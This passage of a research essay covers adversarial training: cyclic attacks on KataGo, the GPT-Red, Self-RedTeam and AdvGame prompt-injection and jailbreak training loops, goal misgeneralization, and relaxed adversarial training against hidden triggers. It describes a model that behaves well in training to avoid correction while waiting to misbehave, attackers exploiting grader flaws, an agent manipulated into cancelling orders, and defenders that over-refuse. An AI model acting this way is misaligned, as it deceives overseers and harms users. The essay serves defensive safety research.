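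The transformer experiment suggests that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network for comparison, and the attacker trained against the transformer beat that network too, so the attack does not rely on a separate flaw in transformers. The type of network may still matter a little. At the same playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable to the original attacker than the convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 program combining both types that handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional one, though still not reliably.

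The shortage of examples explains how the weakness could arise in self-play, but additional ordinary self-play did not correct it. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as it grew stronger.

But a shortage of examples cannot fully explain why the repairs failed. In the nine rounds, the victim played almost a fifth of its games against an opponent that kept trying to capture rings. It learned to stop each attacker, then lost to a ring with a different group inside. This suggests that the network learned to recognise particular kinds of ring rather than the general rule an amateur picks up from a few games.

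The ninth attacker's results against the December 2023 network also support this interpretation. The attacker had trained only against the final victim, yet it won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two networks had learned from different sets of rings but shared a weakness to the same new one. They were not fully independent, however, since both came from KataGo's main training run.

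A reader of *Beyond the Board* who had earlier blamed convolution withdrew that explanation in a comment. He suggested that the gift and atari attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to detect. This fits the fact that both attacks become less effective with more search. It explains the 11 × 11 position less well, because changing a single stone there corrected the transformer's evaluation at the same number of visits.

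Tseng and colleagues conclude that the shared cause is probably either self-play of the AlphaZero type or deep learning more generally. Their experiments can't distinguish between the two, because every program they attacked had learned by self-play. A useful test would train one Go network by self-play and an identical one against a varied population, then attack both with the same budget. If both failed on new rings after training on many others, the way networks generalise would be the more likely cause.

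### Whether a population could repair it

Tseng and colleagues see promise in methods that maintain a population of agents. They suggest that PSRO, or the algorithm behind DeepNash, might automatically discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train programs to withstand them. They tested neither method in Go.

A population would add the variety that the nine rounds lacked, but it would still have to find the attacks. The original attacker needed long training and a search that modelled KataGo's replies. PSRO with ordinary reinforcement learning could easily miss such a strategy and stop too early, as in the example with the hidden strategy H. DeepNash's algorithm needs no separate attackers, but its convergence proof does not cover the neural networks that a game as large as Go requires.

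The compute required is another obstacle. The largest population of attackers that Czempin and Gleave used in Laser Tag was 80, and training that many in Go would take about 112,000 GPU-days if each needed as much training as the atari attacker. That is 2.7 times the total compute used to train the May 2024 KataGo network, and in Laser Tag a population of that size only delayed new attackers.

The nine repairs averaged 31 GPU-days each, so 100 of them would take about 3,100 GPU-days, less than a tenth of what KataGo had already used. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Nobody knows how large the collection would have to be, since each new variation has so far required its own repair.

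They propose two ways to make this practical. One is to find attacks with less computation, for example through latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside a network instead of training a complete opponent. The other is to make the victim learn more from each attack, so that training on a few rings protects it from the rest. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning. All their attackers trained against frozen programs, and a program that changed in response would be harder to attack.

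### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024, and KataGo has changed considerably since then. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million training games by July 2026, and a much larger network had been producing some of the self-play games since April. AI Sensei, a commercial service for analysing Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has also released networks based on transformers, and that these misread complicated fights less often.

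Both changes should make KataGo stronger on average, but neither is good evidence that it can now handle rings. The training site measures progress with about two million rating games between KataGo networks. Like self-play, these games would rarely expose a weakness that all the networks share. The site's list of updates does not mention cyclic attacks.

Switching to transformers is unlikely to be enough on its own, given how Tseng and colleagues' transformer performed. However, their transformer was much weaker than KataGo and had trained without any added ring positions. A transformer trained on KataGo's seeded games would combine two defences that they tested only separately. Researchers could test whether this is enough by continuing to train the large-ring attacker against one of the 2026 networks and reporting the attacker's win rate at several levels of search. The same kind of test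 against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days.

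## Training attackers and defenders together in language models

Developers have applied the exploiter idea to language models, even though an attacker can send a language model any text, whereas a Go attacker can only place stones. They reward one model for making a second model fail, and reward the second for resisting while still doing its task.

Most of this work concerns two kinds of failure. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to help with something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, text with little or no authority over the model overrides instructions with more authority. The injection is direct if the user writes the text, and indirect if the model comes across it during a task, for example in an email or on a web page. Researchers measure jailbreaks and prompt injections by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker makes the model fail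 in the intended way.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a loop that repeats seven steps:

1. The training system picks a task, such as web research or a coding job, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks the place where the attacker may insert text and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
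3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft.
4. The attacker submits a final version. If automatic checks find that it breaks the rules, it earns nothing.
5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns reward if the defender fails in the intended way. The defender earns reward for resisting and completing the original task.
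7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rules let the attacker alter only one tool response (the text a tool such as a search engine returns to the defender) or a few unprotected files. It cannot rewrite the user's instructions.

The third step distinguishes GPT-Red from AlphaStar's main exploiters, which found weaknesses through training and then started again. GPT-Red learns a general skill of probing defenders and uses it to look for a particular defender's weakness during the attempt itself. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of this probing with an attacker that did no learning. It succeeded more often when it made its queries one after another, revising as it went, than when it made the same number of queries as independent attempts.

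OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computation as some of the company's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest documented safety training run for a language model.

### One defender or many

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. An attack that works on the only opponent earns reward every time, so the attacker gains little by trying others. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly resistant to different kinds of attack. AlphaStar's league instead varied the attackers that its main agents faced.

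To see whether this worked, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks that succeeded against each defender and replayed them against the other eight. These attacks did not always work, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor them to each defender. However, the test did not include an attacker trained against only one defender, so it doesn't measure how much variety the extra defenders added.

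A smaller experiment compared three attackers for training a defender: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender's resistance to held-out direct injections rose fastest and furthest with the attacker that learned. During training, that attacker's success rate fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one, much as the lead alternated between the teams in hide-and-seek. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every saved version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was improving overall rather than cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors.

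Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender and worse against others. This makes them a poor source of varied training data, but testing how exploitable a model is requires an attacker specialised against it.

The final training run may have differed from these experiments. Wallace and colleagues list OpenAI's past models, through GPT-5.5, as the defenders in that run, but they do not say which of these kept learning.

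### GPT-Red's attacks on earlier models

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people tried to inject instructions into AI agents. None of the scenarios had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human attackers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

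Training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a system in everyday use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red met all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

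### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. The company had used earlier versions of the attacker in training its production models since GPT-5.2. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks the model in the competition scenarios, with queries allowed | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeed |
| Held-out attacks by GPT-Red, held-out datasets and a held-out domain | The model resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
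| Human attacks from the competition | The model resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| A specialised class of direct injection | The model resists 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Wallace and colleagues made the tests in the second row deliberately hard. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each domain out of training, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model uses tools to work on software. Some grading errors made a perfect score impossible.

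These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 did more than memorise the attacks it had seen. A model could also score well by ignoring or refusing too much, but Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found no change in GPT-5.6's general capability or in how often it refused legitimate requests.

OpenAI ran all of the tests, and they are less informative about attacks unlike GPT-Red's because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test. If GPT-Red consistently misses some weakness, neither the training nor those tests will reveal it. The human attacks avoid this problem, but people wrote them for older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6.

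A persistent attacker can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. The Decoder reports a rate of about 3.8% in the competition scenarios and notes that many attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 18 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists in one scenario may resist there every time. OpenAI also tested the model without the additional safeguards in its products, so success rates against those products should be lower.

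### Whether anyone trained a new attacker against GPT-5.6

In Go, the decisive test was to train a new attacker against the repaired program. Wallace and colleagues do not report doing this with GPT-5.6. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and then attacked the finished GPT-5.6. It could query the new model and revise its attacks, which makes the test much stronger than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red was never trained with rewards for succeeding against GPT-5.6.

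A repair that almost stopped one attacker still left KataGo open to a newly trained one. GPT-5.6 may be more robust than KataGo was, because it learned from a much wider range of attacks. But an attacker's success rate of below 4% isn't enough to establish this, because that attacker was trained on GPT-5.6's predecessors.

OpenAI may soon have the answer, because Wallace and colleagues plan to use each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. A future GPT-Red would probably train against GPT-5.6 or a successor. The most useful result to publish would be how that attacker's success rate against the frozen model changes with further training.

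There is little independent evidence on prompt injection, and the reports by Help Net Security and The Decoder repeat OpenAI's measurements. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes work by external testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many forbidden requests. But that work concerns a different kind of failure from prompt injection.

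### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. Each round of their method, Self-RedTeam, starts with a harmful or benign seed request. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent or a benign one to look suspicious, and the defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. The model reasons before acting in both roles, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.

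A separate judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The table shows the defender's reward if harm and refusal each count for 1 point. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

| Request | Defender's answer | Points for harm | Points for refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 2 |
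| Harmful | Harmless answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Benign | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Benign | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If every request were harmful, a defender that always refused would get the maximum reward of 2. When half the requests are benign, that defender averages 1, while one that refuses the harmful requests and answers the benign ones still gets 2. The attacker also gains reward if its rewritten request keeps the intent of the original and loses reward if it doesn't. Otherwise the attacker could make every request harmful, and a defender that always refused would again get the maximum reward.

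### What the safety theorem assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt. The judge gives each response a score r, which is −1 for an unsafe response, at least 0 for a safe one, and 0 for a plain refusal. The attacker tries to minimize r, and the defender tries to maximize it.

Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt still drew an unsafe response. The attacker could send that prompt every time, giving the defender a score of −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least that well, so the defender's equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could earn 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its policy, which cannot happen at an equilibrium.

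Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge, so the result does not protect against the judge's mistakes.

The proof has another gap: it treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually pick their responses partly at random. A defender that scored 0.5 on 90% of its responses to some prompt and −1 on the other 10% would average 0.35, which is better than refusing. If the attacker could hold the defender's score to 0 with other prompts, it would gain nothing by using this one. The occasional unsafe responses could then remain at equilibrium, and a user might still send the prompt that triggers them.

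In practice, the defender must also answer benign requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as a restriction on which defenders the game allows, and they state that the theorem still holds. But the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction rules out. The proof would need another defender that answers every benign request and is safe on every prompt. The existence of such a defender is a much stronger assumption than the original one about refusal.

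### Self-RedTeam's results

The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The difference was larger when the attacks were classified by tactic. The attacker with the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's. This agrees with what Wallace and colleagues observed when they trained attackers alone.

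Liu and colleagues report that attack success fell by up to 95% in models that had already had ordinary safety training. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised requests still succeeded much more often. On a set of them from WildJailbreak, the rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama and from 86.4% to 48.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain requests from WildJailbreak also served as training seeds.

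The defender did benefit from an attacker that kept learning. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the disguised requests succeeded 50.5% of the time after training against fixed attacks and 37.2% after training with Self-RedTeam. The defender trained on fixed attacks had quickly become almost perfect against them, so its training results did not show how often it would fail against other attacks.

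### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains a separate model for each role.

AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way of declining. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender confuse harmful and benign requests, which gibberish does not achieve. The attacker is rewarded for a compliant answer to a harmful seed, and for a deflection in response to a benign one, meaning safe information on a related subject instead of what the user asked for.

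The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues consider language models more reliable at comparing answers than at giving them numerical scores. They treat those choices as evidence of an underlying reward. As in AlphaStar, training also penalizes each model for departing from the model it started from. Here the penalty keeps the attacks close to ordinary readable text.

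The table gives the attack success rates that Paulus and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B on three fixed sets of attacks. Each of the last three rows shows a version of AdvGame with one part changed.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame with an attacker that does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
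| AdvGame with numerical scores from the judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame without averaging the models' parameters | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker roughly halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but the judge's method and averaging parameters over time made a larger difference. A weak result from attacker-defender training may therefore be due more to the learning method than to the quality of the attacker.

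AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is harder to interpret because the two methods had very different compute budgets. Self-RedTeam's runs took about two to four hours on four GPUs, while AdvGame's had up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type. AdvGame also increased refusals in some cases. Its Llama model complied with only 69.9% of benign requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8% for the original model. Self-RedTeam's figure was similar, at 72.8%.

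### Judges, invalid attacks and refusals

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal and who has won. Developers who train language models as attackers and defenders have to provide their own way of judging both, and an attacker can earn reward from any mistake in those judgments.

| Problem | GPT-Red | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text could be an attack | Uses many kinds of task and limits what the attacker can change | Rewrites a large set of seed requests | Rewrites seed requests and penalises unusual text |
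| The judge can be wrong | Uses program code to grade some tasks and language models for others | Checks the results with other judges and labelled tests | Compares two answers instead of scoring each |
| An attack can break the rules | Gives it no reward | Penalises a change of intent | Never prefers an attack that changes the intent |
| Refusing everything can win | Rewards completing the original task | Includes benign requests and penalises refusing them | Prefers the more helpful answer to a benign request |

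The remedies reduce these problems but do not remove them. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions or flaws in the grading, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator. A defender trained on such cases may learn more about the grader's quirks than about real attacks. In Self-RedTeam's experiments, the attacker trained against a fixed defender preserved the original request's intent only about 60% of the time.

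Liu and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with the original, WildGuard. The new model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. This is good evidence that the defender had not simply learned to score well with one judge, though both judges could make the same mistakes.

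The refusal problem also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggest for finding Go attacks more efficiently. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's compliance on one test of benign requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### New attacks on the finished models

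Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also tested their finished defenders with automated attacks that adapt to the model. These attacks are closer to the decisive test in Go than a fixed set would be, but they search for prompts rather than train a new attacker. The table gives the attack success rates that Paulus and colleagues reported against Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
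|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable text) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable text) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG (often unreadable text, requires the model's weights) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten attempts per request | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's defender resisted readable attacks much better than Self-RedTeam's did, but it had no advantage against GCG, which produces largely unreadable text. AdvGame's training attacker stayed close to ordinary language, so the defender had little practice with such text. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their method to readable attacks and suggest that other defences could handle the rest.

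Self-RedTeam had a similar gap. It was trained on single exchanges. Liu and colleagues tested three of its Qwen models against X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation. X-Teaming's success rate was 76% to 88% before Self-RedTeam training and 62% to 80% after it. PAIR, which works in a single turn, succeeded only 11% to 19% of the time in the same evaluation. For both defenders, the most successful attack was of a kind the training attacker had not been set up to produce.

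## Whether an exploiter can expose a wrong goal

A successful attack shows that an agent fails, but not why. The agent may be trying to win and misjudging the position, or it may be competently pursuing another goal that always coincided with winning during training. Better judgement would fix the first problem, but it would make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

### Goal misgeneralization and CoinRun

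In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in conditions unlike its training. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible, while in goal misgeneralization it keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. Box surfing in hide-and-seek was neither kind of failure, because it earned the seekers a high reward.

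One of the researchers' first demonstrations used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

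The agent's training used a critic, a second network output that predicts future reward. Its predictions were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's prediction was typically highest just before the wall. Apparently the agent had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

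Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. In both cases, the researchers had to know to separate the coin from the end of the level. An exploiter might separate them without being told to, if the rules of the game allow it.

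### A flag on a gold tile

In an invented game on a small grid, a runner scores 1 for touching a flag within 20 moves and −1 otherwise, and its opponent scores the opposite. The flag stands on the grid's only gold tile in every training game. The runner has learned to reach the gold tile, but in these games it moves exactly as it would if it had learned to reach the flag.

Suppose the opponent can place obstacles but cannot touch the flag, and the best blocker stops the runner in 30% of games. The runner's average score is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A flag-seeking runner would also average 0.4, because it would respond to every obstacle just as this runner does. Even if more training let the blocker find every flaw in the runner's route planning, the wrong goal would never affect a result.

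If the opponent carries the flag to another tile before the runner sets off, the gold-seeking runner goes to the empty gold tile and loses. The flag-seeking runner still averages 0.4 if the flag is no harder to reach there.

| Share of games in which the opponent moves the flag | Flag-seeking runner | Gold-seeking runner | Cost of the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.372 | 0.028 |
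| 50% | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 |

An exploiter that occasionally tries moving the flag wins whenever it does, so reinforcement learning soon makes this its regular strategy. If the runner then trains against the exploiter, going for gold reduces its reward by 1.4 per game, so it has a strong incentive to learn to go for the flag.

### When an opponent can find the error

The example generalises. Let F be a policy with the intended goal and G a policy with the wrong one, and suppose they act identically except where the two goals call for different actions. Against an opponent σ,

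v(F, σ) − v(G, σ) = Σ d(s) ℓ(s).

The sum runs over the states s in which F and G first act differently. The share of games that reach s is d(s), and ℓ(s) is how much more reward F earns than G from s onwards. Play before s is the same for both policies, so it cancels.

G therefore loses nothing from a wrong goal if every such state has d(s) = 0 or ℓ(s) = 0. To expose the goal, the opponent must be able to reach a state where the two goals differ, and the reward must reflect the loss. An opponent that moves the flag can reach such a state, unlike the blocker, but it would still learn nothing if the referee awarded the runner a point for standing on gold.

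GPT-Red, which attacks language models, could alter only one tool response or a few files, so it could not expose a wrong goal that affects behaviour only in circumstances those changes could not create. An attacker also gets no reward for exposing a wrong goal if the grader approves of what the model does in pursuit of it.

An exploiter that learns from winning and losing needs the wrong goal to cause a loss in the reward, but other methods may not. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent called ACE, which kept learning after the coin had moved, learned the correct goal without receiving any reward information in the new levels. But ACE still had to encounter levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end.

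Even when an exploiter wins, the win does not show which fault the agent has. Moving the flag would beat a runner with the wrong goal, but it would also beat one that was looking for the flag and could recognise it only against a gold background. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as what each runner predicts will happen and whether more planning time changes its choice.

### Misjudgement in Go

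The rules of Go decide who wins, so any wrong goal that loses games lowers the reward. An attacker that can only place stones could expose some of these goals. Suppose a program had learned to capture as many stones as possible, which usually helps it win. The attacker could sacrifice stones in one area to gain more territory elsewhere. If the program judged positions accurately, its estimated chance of winning would fall while it kept capturing.

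KataGo, by contrast, remains confident of winning while the cyclic attack unfolds, as *Adversarial policies in Go* describes. This suggests that KataGo fails to detect the danger, but confidence doesn't rule out a wrong goal, because the CoinRun critic also predicted a high reward at the end wall when there was no coin.

The effect of search is better evidence. Deeper search can reach the positions where KataGo's estimate drops sharply, and it corrected most of the blunders in the first set of positions that Wang and colleagues re-examined. Search would help much less if the network still rated positions highly after the capture, as the CoinRun critic rated the end wall highly whether or not the coin was there.

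The fault is also specific to rings. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator David Wu points out that the program solves other problems about whether a group with liberties inside it will survive, but fails consistently when a large ring is present. A program that had learned to neglect the safety of its groups should also lose groups of other shapes.

If Wu is right that the network miscounts a ring's liberties, KataGo has the right goal but the wrong concept. A correct count needs extra memory to record which points have already been counted, according to a discussion under *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard*. Without that memory, a program could have the goal of keeping its stones alive and still evaluate a doomed ring as safe.

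The evidence supports reading the cyclic fault as one of competence, but there is no formal test that could confirm it in Go. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's behaviour:

- **Agent:** the behaviour comes from pursuing one of a set of possible goals.
- **Device:** the behaviour comes from a policy that was not optimised for any goal.

Under this test, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent explanation fits better and the reward is low. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour for a policy that went to the goal's old location, and 6.7% for one that got stuck.

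Applying the test to Go would require a list of possible goals with a probability for each. If the list were broad enough, even KataGo's mistake could count as successfully pursuing some odd goal, such as maximising a faulty count of liberties. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful probabilities are hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into their framework.

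The attacks on KataGo are therefore strong evidence that exploiters can find misjudgements. They provide little evidence about how well exploiters find wrong goals.

### Triggers that nobody can produce

The opponent in the flag game can create the situation that exposes the runner's goal. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that, for some bad behaviour, no adversary could do this in training.

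His example is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Anyone can check a pair of factors with one multiplication, but nobody has published the correct pair, so even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. The model could pass every test and then misbehave years later, once somebody had found the factors.

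This is worse than the hidden strategy H in the extended game of rock-paper-scissors, which a learner with enough games would eventually find. Evan Hubinger develops the argument in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce. Another example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, so the adversary cannot even be sure that a triggering input exists.

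The "inner alignment" in the title is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' term for a problem that arises when a trained model searches for ways to achieve an objective: making that objective match the one used to train the model. Hubinger worries that such a model could learn to behave well during training to avoid correction, while looking for a reliable sign that training is over.

Some situations can be created but are too dangerous to use as tests. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes the problem of ensuring that AI systems reject catastrophic options when developers cannot safely offer them those options as a test.

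Ordinary testing has limits even without a hidden trigger. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in all n training steps. He assumes that the chance of acceptable behaviour is the same at every step, that steps are independent, and that every value of this chance was equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one unacceptable action in the next m steps is then

m / (m + n + 1).

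After a million acceptable steps, the probability of at least one unacceptable step is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. These figures assume that the model faces the same mix of situations in use as in training. A trigger that appears only after training violates that assumption.

### Searching over descriptions

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, which makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a set of inputs, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing one. An overseer then inspects the model and judges how it would behave if it received such an input.

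In Hubinger's version, training penalises the model by

P(x fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that x fits),

where x is an input that the model receives in use. The adversary looks for a description that makes this product large.

Suppose one input in 10,000 will contain the factors, and the overseer estimates a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave. The penalty is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. A broader description might fit half of all inputs but carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of misbehaviour, for a penalty of 0.000005. The adversary would choose the first description because its penalty is higher, even though the adversary cannot write an input that fits it.

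In the flag game, an adversary that cannot move the flag could still propose the condition "the flag is not on the gold tile". An overseer who understood the runner's network might see that the runner heads for gold wherever the flag is. Training could then penalise the wrong goal even if no game had exposed it.

The method targets wrong goals more than misjudgements. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, along with failing to do anything useful. KataGo's failure to save a ring of stones would probably be acceptable by this standard, even though it loses the game.

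### The overseer's problem

Relaxed adversarial training moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer. An adversary could propose "inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably", leaving the overseer to work out whether any exist. Hubinger acknowledges this and concludes that the method has little chance of success without tools for understanding a model's internal workings.

The overseer must also recognise when a model is safe. If it cannot understand a model, it should remain uncertain and keep penalising the model, even if the model is harmless. Hubinger thinks the hardest requirement is finding a model that performs competitively and is transparent enough for the overseer to verify.

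He proposes building the adversary and overseer from a strengthened version of the model itself, with people involved at least at first. This could help both keep up with a capable model, but a model with the wrong goal might then help to judge itself. One suggested safeguard is to have an older, trusted version check each new one.

A reader of Hubinger's post also objected that penalising the faults an overseer detects may teach the model to hide them. Hubinger replied that the overseer needs to work only before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he argued, the problem is ordinary overfitting to the overseer's judgements, which he thinks is solvable. The repairs in Go give some reason for caution, since training removed the known attacks but left similar, undiscovered ones.

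Relaxed adversarial training has not yet been tested in Go. Tseng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that it might find attacks with less computation, but they did not try it in their experiments. A test in Go would also cover only part of the idea, because the attacker can play out a ring on the board and does not need an input it cannot compute, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

In latent adversarial training, a related method, the adversary also doesn't need to find an input. Liu and colleagues tested it on language models, but only with requests that people can write, so their results don't show whether it can remove a hidden trigger.

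In a more direct test, researchers would plant a secret trigger for bad behaviour in a model, then give the adversary and overseer access to its network but no input containing the trigger. The researchers could measure how often the pair described the trigger correctly. They could then train the model against that description and use the real trigger to check whether the bad behaviour was gone.
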